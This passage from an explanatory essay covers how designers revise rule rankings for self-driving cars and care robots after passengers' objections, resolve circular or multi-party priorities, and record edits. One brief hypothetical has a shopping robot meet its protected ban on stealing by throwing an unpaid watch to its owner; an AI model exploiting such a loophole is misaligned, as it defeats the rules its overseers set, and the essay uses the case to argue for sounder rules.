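**List the situations whose best plan changes.** The designer replays recorded and simulated situations under the old and new rankings and keeps those in which the car does something different. For a swap of neighbouring rules, the test for a plan that minimises both violations identifies them exactly. The list might include these cases:

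| Situation | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Van unloading for two minutes | Crosses the line and passes | Waits |
| Slow cyclist on a long, empty road | Crosses the line and passes | Follows the cyclist |
| Fallen tree across the whole lane | Crosses the line and passes | Waits until someone removes it |

An oncoming car that drifts into the lane wouldn't appear on the list, because the collision rule decides what to do in both rankings.

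The person should see the most consequential changes, including sharp increases in the violation of an important rule and smaller changes that would happen every day. For each change, they should see the manoeuvres produced by the old and new rankings and how much each one violates the rules. It is probably best not to reveal which ranking produced which manoeuvre, since people may defend an edit because they asked for it.

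An average score can hide the changes that matter most. The most accurate model that Helou and colleagues trained, a random forest, matched the group's preference in 82.3 per cent of pairs, more than the rulebook did. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen it, even though in one scenario it rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, and 29 of 34 judges preferred the opposite.

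The designer should also include some randomly chosen changes, because the rules may not measure what makes a result bad. Even if a person accepts 20 randomly chosen changes in a row, they could still reject as many as 14 per cent of all such changes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reducing that limit to 5 per cent takes about 60 approvals in a row, more than most passengers would have the patience for.

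Recorded journeys contain few rare events, so the designer also needs to search simulations for bad results. Chang and colleagues describe traffic situations in Scenic, a programming language in which a designer can give ranges for details such as speed and braking force. A search program picks values from these ranges, simulates the situation, scores the violations and uses the score to guide its next choice.

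They tested this on two driving agents in 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California, with 30 samples of each scenario. At about 20 seconds per sample, testing one agent takes roughly 38 hours if the simulations run one after another. In the common scenarios without pedestrians, the simpler agent broke at least one rule in 77 per cent of samples, and the search found 168 different combinations of broken rules.

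Small variations of one situation can produce different conflicts. In one scenario, the car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns across its path. With some parameter values the car collides, and with others it leaves the drivable area to avoid the collision. A designer should therefore test variations of the incident that led to the objection as well as new situations.

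A designer searching for bad results of an edit shouldn't score them only by the edited ranking. Chang and colleagues give each broken rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. If the shopping robot's errand outranks the ban on stealing, an incomplete errand scores 2 and a theft scores 1. A search for high scores would treat an incomplete trip without theft as worse than a completed trip with one. Scoring with the old ranking as well, or checking each rule separately, would reveal the thefts.

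The designer can select situations that differ from each other to avoid showing a person many versions of the same problem. Chang and colleagues describe each scenario by a list of attributes, such as who is turning and who is ahead. They repeatedly add the scenario that differs most from those already chosen. After they had chosen 100 of 3,232 scenarios, each remaining scenario differed from at least one chosen scenario in no more than two of seven attributes.

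**The designer can narrow the edit if the person rejects some results.** Suppose the passenger accepts waiting for the van and following the cyclist for a while, but not waiting behind the tree. The designer could make lane keeping outrank progress only when the car expects the delay to be short, but that prediction would be wrong if, for example, the van's driver had gone to lunch. A limit on how long the car has already waited is easier to check. After three minutes, say, the old ranking would apply again, and the car would pass the tree.

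The condition should depend on facts that the car can observe before it chooses a plan. If the condition depended on the plan, it could be true for one plan and false for another, and the planner would have no single ranking to compare them with. The designer then has to repeat the tests with this condition, including cases on either side of its limit. A passenger might accept a three-minute wait for a van but object if the car pulls out just as the van is about to leave.

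### The cost of many exceptions

Each condition can correct a real mistake, but ten independent yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 possible contexts, and a contradiction or a bad result may occur in only one of them. Each exception is also supported by less evidence than the general ranking. The Reasonable Crowd data, for example, has about 18 pairs per scenario.

Exceptions also make the agent harder to explain. With a single ranking, a passenger can learn that the car crossed the line because progress outranks lane keeping. With many exceptions, the passenger also needs to know which conditions applied and whether the car detected them correctly. Helou and colleagues regard the rulebook as by far the easiest of their models to interpret, and the random forest was only about four percentage points more accurate. A long list of exceptions could make the rulebook much harder to interpret for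 a similar or smaller gain in accuracy.

Making an exception for one pair of rules takes less work than writing a new ranking for a whole scenario. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs by Helou and colleagues' formula, n(n − 1)/2, and a new ranking may change the order of any of them. An exception that swaps two neighbouring rules changes the order of only that pair, and the designer can use the test above to find the affected plans.

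When several exceptions have the same cause, the rule often needs a better definition. If people want the car to hold its course when pedestrians approach it, when cyclists ride up beside it and when another driver cuts in close, the designer could split the clearance rule according to who closed the gap instead of writing three exceptions. The split would cover all three cases and might also cover one that nobody had thought to test, such as an approaching skateboarder.

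## Handling repeated objections and several people

An edit that passes all these tests may still need to change after the next objection, because people who share a car can ask for priorities that are each reasonable but can't all hold at once.

### Three objections that form a circle

Suppose a vehicle blocks part of the lane. The car can cross the line, which breaks the lane-keeping rule, squeeze past, which breaks the clearance rule, or wait, which breaks the progress rule. Since each option breaks exactly one rule, the car picks the option that breaks the lowest-ranked one. Passengers object on three days running, and each time the designer makes the smallest change that produces the manoeuvre the passenger wanted. (The example is made up.)

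| Day | Ranking that morning | What the car does | What the passenger wants | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Clearance, progress, lane keeping | Crosses the line | Waiting | Lane keeping over progress |
| Tuesday | Clearance, lane keeping, progress | Waits | Squeezing past | Progress over clearance |
| Wednesday | Lane keeping, progress, clearance | Squeezes past | Crossing the line | Clearance over lane keeping |
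| Thursday | Progress, clearance, lane keeping | Crosses the line | | |

On Thursday the car does what Monday's passenger objected to. No two of the claims contradict each other, so a designer who compared each new claim with each earlier one would find nothing wrong. The problem doesn't show in the strict ranking either, because Wednesday's edit undid Monday's without a warning.

To detect the circle, the designer has to store the claims separately from the ranking, as a graph. Each rule is a point, and each claim is an arrow from the lower rule to the higher one. Before adding Wednesday's arrow, from lane keeping to clearance, the software follows the existing arrows from clearance. They lead to progress and then to lane keeping, so the new arrow would close a circle. The search follows each arrow at most once, which takes a fraction of a second even with 200 rules. If each arrow is labelled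 with its objection, the designer also learns that Wednesday's claim conflicts with Monday's and Tuesday's taken together.

### Four ways to break the circle

The designer can refuse Wednesday's edit. This keeps the car's behaviour stable, but it favours whoever objected first. Wednesday's passenger may have had the best reason of the three, such as the car having passed too close to a cyclist.

If the newest claim wins, the designer has to delete an older one. Deleting Tuesday's claim would leave clearance above lane keeping and lane keeping above progress, so the car would wait, which isn't what Wednesday's passenger asked for. The designer therefore has to delete Monday's claim instead, and Monday's passenger will probably object again on the next ride. This approach suits a car with one owner, whose latest statement is usually the best guide to what they want now.

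If a single owner made all three claims, the designer can show them the three manoeuvres side by side and ask which is best. The answer may reveal that the claims were consistent. Suppose the car's manoeuvre had a violation cost of 3 each time and the one the owner wanted had a cost of 1. The owner preferred a short wait to a wide crossing, a slightly narrow gap to a long wait, and a small crossing to a very narrow gap. No strict ranking satisfies all three claims, but a weighted sum with equal weights does. In that case the three rules belong on the same level, and the mistake was to turn each objection into a ranking.

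If the designer makes "clearance over lane keeping" conditional, so that it applies only on roads with a cyclist ahead, the circle disappears everywhere else. Behind a cyclist, all three claims still apply, so the designer has to suspend at least one of the other two there. If the designer suspends only Monday's claim, the car crosses the line to pass the cyclist, as Wednesday's passenger wanted. But when oncoming traffic prevents this, the car squeezes past the cyclist, because progress still outranks clearance. Suspending both of the other claims there and restoring Monday morning's ranking works better, because the car then crosses the line if it can and otherwise waits.

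### When the newest rule goes on top

The 2019 dialogue system gives every new norm priority over the existing ones, so with several people, the robot's behaviour depends on the order in which they spoke. Suppose one resident tells a household robot to stay out of the study, where she works, and another tells it to bring him his medicine, which is in the study. If she speaks first, the medicine rule takes priority and the robot enters the study. If he speaks first, the robot stays out and he doesn't get his medicine.

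If each instruction moves one rule to the top of the ranking, instructions about three different rules can produce six different rankings, depending on their order. People would soon learn to speak last or repeat themselves. Storing claims of the form "this rule over that one" avoids the problem, because the same claims produce the same graph in any order. Their order matters only if they form a cycle and the designer resolves it in favor of the newest claim.

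The same dependence on order can arise inside a single rule. Researchers have developed a rule language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, known as SLEEC rules, in which a default is followed by a list of exceptions that start with "unless". Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains:

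- By default, the robot opens them.
- Unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why.
- Unless the user is distressed, in which case it warns the user and opens them.

When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the one added last, so it opens the curtains for someone who is both undressed and distressed. If someone had added the same two exceptions in the opposite order, it would refuse to open them.

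A designer also has to know exactly how the software reads the list. Casadei and colleagues describe the active exception as the last one whose condition holds, but their formula also requires the conditions of all earlier exceptions to hold. If a user is distressed but dressed, the robot gives a warning before opening the curtains under the description, but opens them without one under the formula.

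### Who may change what

Some priorities may be too important for a passenger to change. Censi and colleagues argue for keeping safety rules at the top and using data to learn other settings, such as how much room a car leaves around obstacles. The car can then adapt to local driving habits. In their view, this never compromises safety, even if someone supplies hostile data.

A strict ranking provides this protection in one sense, because no change to the lower rules can lead to a plan with a worse safety score. A weighted sum does not guarantee this.

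A plan with a perfect safety score can still be dangerous. Suppose the only protected rule is to avoid collisions, and the car has learned from hostile data that a gap of five centimetres is enough. A plan that passes a pedestrian at five centimetres and one that leaves two metres both satisfy this rule fully. The car then uses the lower rules to decide between them and picks the closer pass because it is quicker. If the pedestrian stumbles, the car has no room to avoid them. The designer could make the protected rule measure the risk of a collision instead of predicted contact, or also protect a minimum distance from people. The car could still learn to leave more room than that minimum, but not less.

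The protected rules also have to cover every way of causing the harm. The shopping robot's ban on stealing forbids it to leave while holding unpaid goods. Suppose the ban is protected, and the errand requires only that the robot's owner ends up with both items. The robot could buy the glasses, throw the unpaid watch through the door to the owner, and leave. It would satisfy both the ban and the errand, because it holds nothing unpaid when it leaves.

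To stop malicious users from changing norms at will, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove norms, and that some moral norms should perhaps be impossible to remove. These measures wouldn't be enough in their own system, because someone who can't remove the ban on stealing can still add a norm that outranks it. Permissions therefore have to cover adding, removing and reordering rules, as well as changing thresholds and how the planner measures violations.

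Protection can also block a correct objection. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that calls for emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. To respect the person's autonomy, it must not call without their assent. But an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot could never call for help for them. An automatic check revealed the problem, and the researchers limited the assent requirement to people who are responsive. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

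A carer who objected to the original rule could not have changed it if the rule had been protected and nobody had run the check. Protected rules therefore need a slower process for changes, in which the objection goes to a manufacturer or regulator who can test and approve the edit. Permissions can also depend on the direction of the change. For example, a passenger could be allowed to increase the minimum distance from pedestrians but not to reduce it.

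### Separate levels for law, manufacturer and user

The simplest way to combine several parties' priorities is to give each party its own level, with the law at the top, the manufacturer below it and the user at the bottom. Each party edits only its own level, so edits can't create a cycle of priorities that spans levels. But even the manufacturer's least important rule then outranks all of the user's rules. For example, if a manufacturer worried about liability wants its care robot to call for help after every fall, the robot will call even when a user who has only slipped tells it not to.

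A milder version ranks the parties' decisions instead of their rules. The regulator ranks the pairs of rules it cares about, the manufacturer can rank only the pairs that are still unranked, and the user can rank whatever pairs remain. Ranking an unranked pair preserves every strict comparison, so no party can overturn a more senior party's decision. The regulator could rank the user's refusal above the manufacturer's wish to call, but the user has a say only if the regulator and manufacturer leave some pairs unranked. Censi and colleagues propose something similar for different countries, where each country adds its own rules and priorities to a shared base rulebook.

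### Argument among the parties

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues propose a software adviser, rejecting both a fixed order of parties and majority rule. The adviser stores each party's rules and treats every conclusion drawn from them as an argument. An argument can defeat another that contradicts it, and the adviser looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together.

Their main example is a smart speaker that picks up information about a threat to many lives. The user has one rule that the speaker should protect privacy and another that it should report such threats. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a threat. The law requires the speaker to comply with the law in general and requires companies that do business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The adviser goes through four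 steps and can stop as soon as no conflict remains:

1. It considers each party alone. The law's arguments favour compliance, the user's favour privacy and the manufacturer's favour collecting data, so the parties disagree.
2. It puts all the arguments together. Two options remain: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy.
3. It combines the rules themselves, so that a conclusion from one party's rule can trigger another party's rule. The manufacturer has a rule that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, which triggers the duty to follow the GDPR. There are now three options instead of two.
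4. It applies rules about which party takes precedence in which situation. The law outranks the manufacturer when the device collects user data, and it outranks the user when there is a threat. The speaker therefore obeys the law, follows the GDPR and reports the threat.

Combining the rules made the disagreement worse in this example, but it can also resolve a disagreement. In a variant where the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, the conflict disappears at the third step without anyone ranking the parties.

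This approach lets a party challenge a fact instead of a priority. For example, if a system is about to call the police because of something it heard, the household can reply that the speakers were children. But the last step requires rules of precedence written in advance, which Liao and colleagues take as given. If two parties dispute who should take precedence, the adviser shifts their disagreement to that question without settling it, and some conflicts may remain tied after all four steps. The number of possible sets of arguments also grows exponentially from one step to the next, so for self-driving vehicles, Liao and colleagues suggest using the best answer available when time runs out.

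### Compromises written as exceptions

A single SLEEC rule can express a compromise between several concerns. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting drone that sounds an alarm when its camera starts. If someone is nearby, it flies home instead, because a loud alarm would be antisocial. But if the temperature is above 35°C, it needn't do either, since there is probably a fire and fighting it matters more than a bystander's privacy. Anyone reading the rule can see which concern prevails in which circumstances, and nobody has to rank the parties.

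The parties have to negotiate each exception in advance, and exceptions in different rules can still conflict. Yaman and colleagues built software that checks pairs of rules for such conflicts. Calinescu and colleagues used this method to find one in the care robot's original rules. If a person on the floor refuses help, the robot must wait four minutes before calling. If a smoke alarm goes off a minute into that wait, another rule requires the robot to call within two minutes. Shortening the wait to one minute solves the problem, because the wait then always ends before the smoke-alarm deadline. Checking pairs can miss problems that involve three or more rules, so Calinescu and colleagues also recommend a tool that analyses all the rules together.

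Two of the 2026 papers consider how to adapt such rules to individuals. Calinescu and colleagues point out that designers may not know a user's social or cultural preferences until the robot is in use. They see updating the rules at that point, without losing the guarantees from the earlier checks, as an open problem.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a system that allows designers to add and remove rules while a robot is running. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot, and found that enforcing the rules added a negligible delay. Their scenario is a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, where nine rules govern a robot that guides patients through meals and exercises. During training, it shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, with three exceptions:

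- If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

A rehabilitation centre could use such a system to give one patient a personal exception, such as "unless I've asked you to leave me alone". If someone added it to the end of the list, it would override the exception for physical problems, and the robot wouldn't call a nurse for an injured patient who had asked to be left alone. Personal exceptions should go before the safety exceptions, and the software should enforce this order so that the result doesn't depend on who edited the rule last.

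### Why a majority vote can go in circles

It may seem fairer to let everyone vote on each pair of rules. Suppose three people who share a car have these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lane keeping | Progress | Clearance |
| Ben | Progress | Clearance | Lane keeping |
| Chloe | Clearance | Lane keeping | Progress |

Ana and Chloe outvote Ben to put lane keeping over progress. Ana and Ben outvote Chloe to put progress over clearance. Ben and Chloe outvote Ana to put clearance over lane keeping. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form the same circle as the three passengers' claims. This is Condorcet's paradox.

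Three voters can rank three rules in 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a circle. That is about 6 per cent if every combination is equally likely, and the proportion rises with more rules. Real voters agree more than random ones, especially about safety, so circles are probably rarer in practice. Another method chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes. It always produces a ranking, but in this example Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings tie, so someone still has to choose one.

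Even without a circle, a vote reflects only the preferences of the people who take part. The cyclist whom the car squeezes past has a stake in the clearance rule but isn't in the car. People's votes may also depend on their role. Liao and colleagues cite research finding that people, as pedestrians, prefer cars that would sacrifice their passenger to save several pedestrians, but don't want to buy one. A vote among owners would therefore probably give a different ranking from a vote among everyone on the street, so someone has to decide beforehand who can vote.

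### What to record for each edit

Whatever method the designer uses, somebody may later want to review an edit or undo it. A record of Wednesday's edit could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | A recording of the incident, the three available manoeuvres with their violation costs, and the ranking in force that morning |
| Claim | The passenger's own words, their role, and the designer's reading: clearance over lane keeping |
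| Edit | From "lane keeping, progress, clearance" to "progress, clearance, lane keeping", with the reason for choosing it and the name of whoever approved it |
| Comparisons reversed | Crossing the line now beats squeezing past, and it also beats waiting |

The passenger's own words matter because the designer may have misunderstood them. The comparisons show who else the edit affects. Wednesday's passenger never asked for crossing to be preferred to waiting, and Monday's passenger had asked for the opposite. The designer could have seen this and contacted Monday's passenger before approving the edit. For an edit with wider effects, the last entry should also list the saved test situations in which the agent's best plan changed.

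The designer should also record refused objections. One passenger's complaint about a protected rule may be a misunderstanding, but if twenty passengers make the same complaint, the regulator or manufacturer should review the rule.

Undoing an edit takes more than restoring the old ranking. If the designer decides that Monday's edit was a mistake, restoring Monday morning's ranking would also erase Tuesday's and Wednesday's edits. Reapplying those edits to the old ranking isn't safe either, because Tuesday's passenger objected to waiting, and the car waited only because of Monday's edit. Under the original ranking, the car would have crossed the line, and the passenger might not have objected. The designer can see this connection because the record includes the ranking in force at the time. They can then replay Tuesday's incident without Monday's edit and ask the passenger whether they still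 object.
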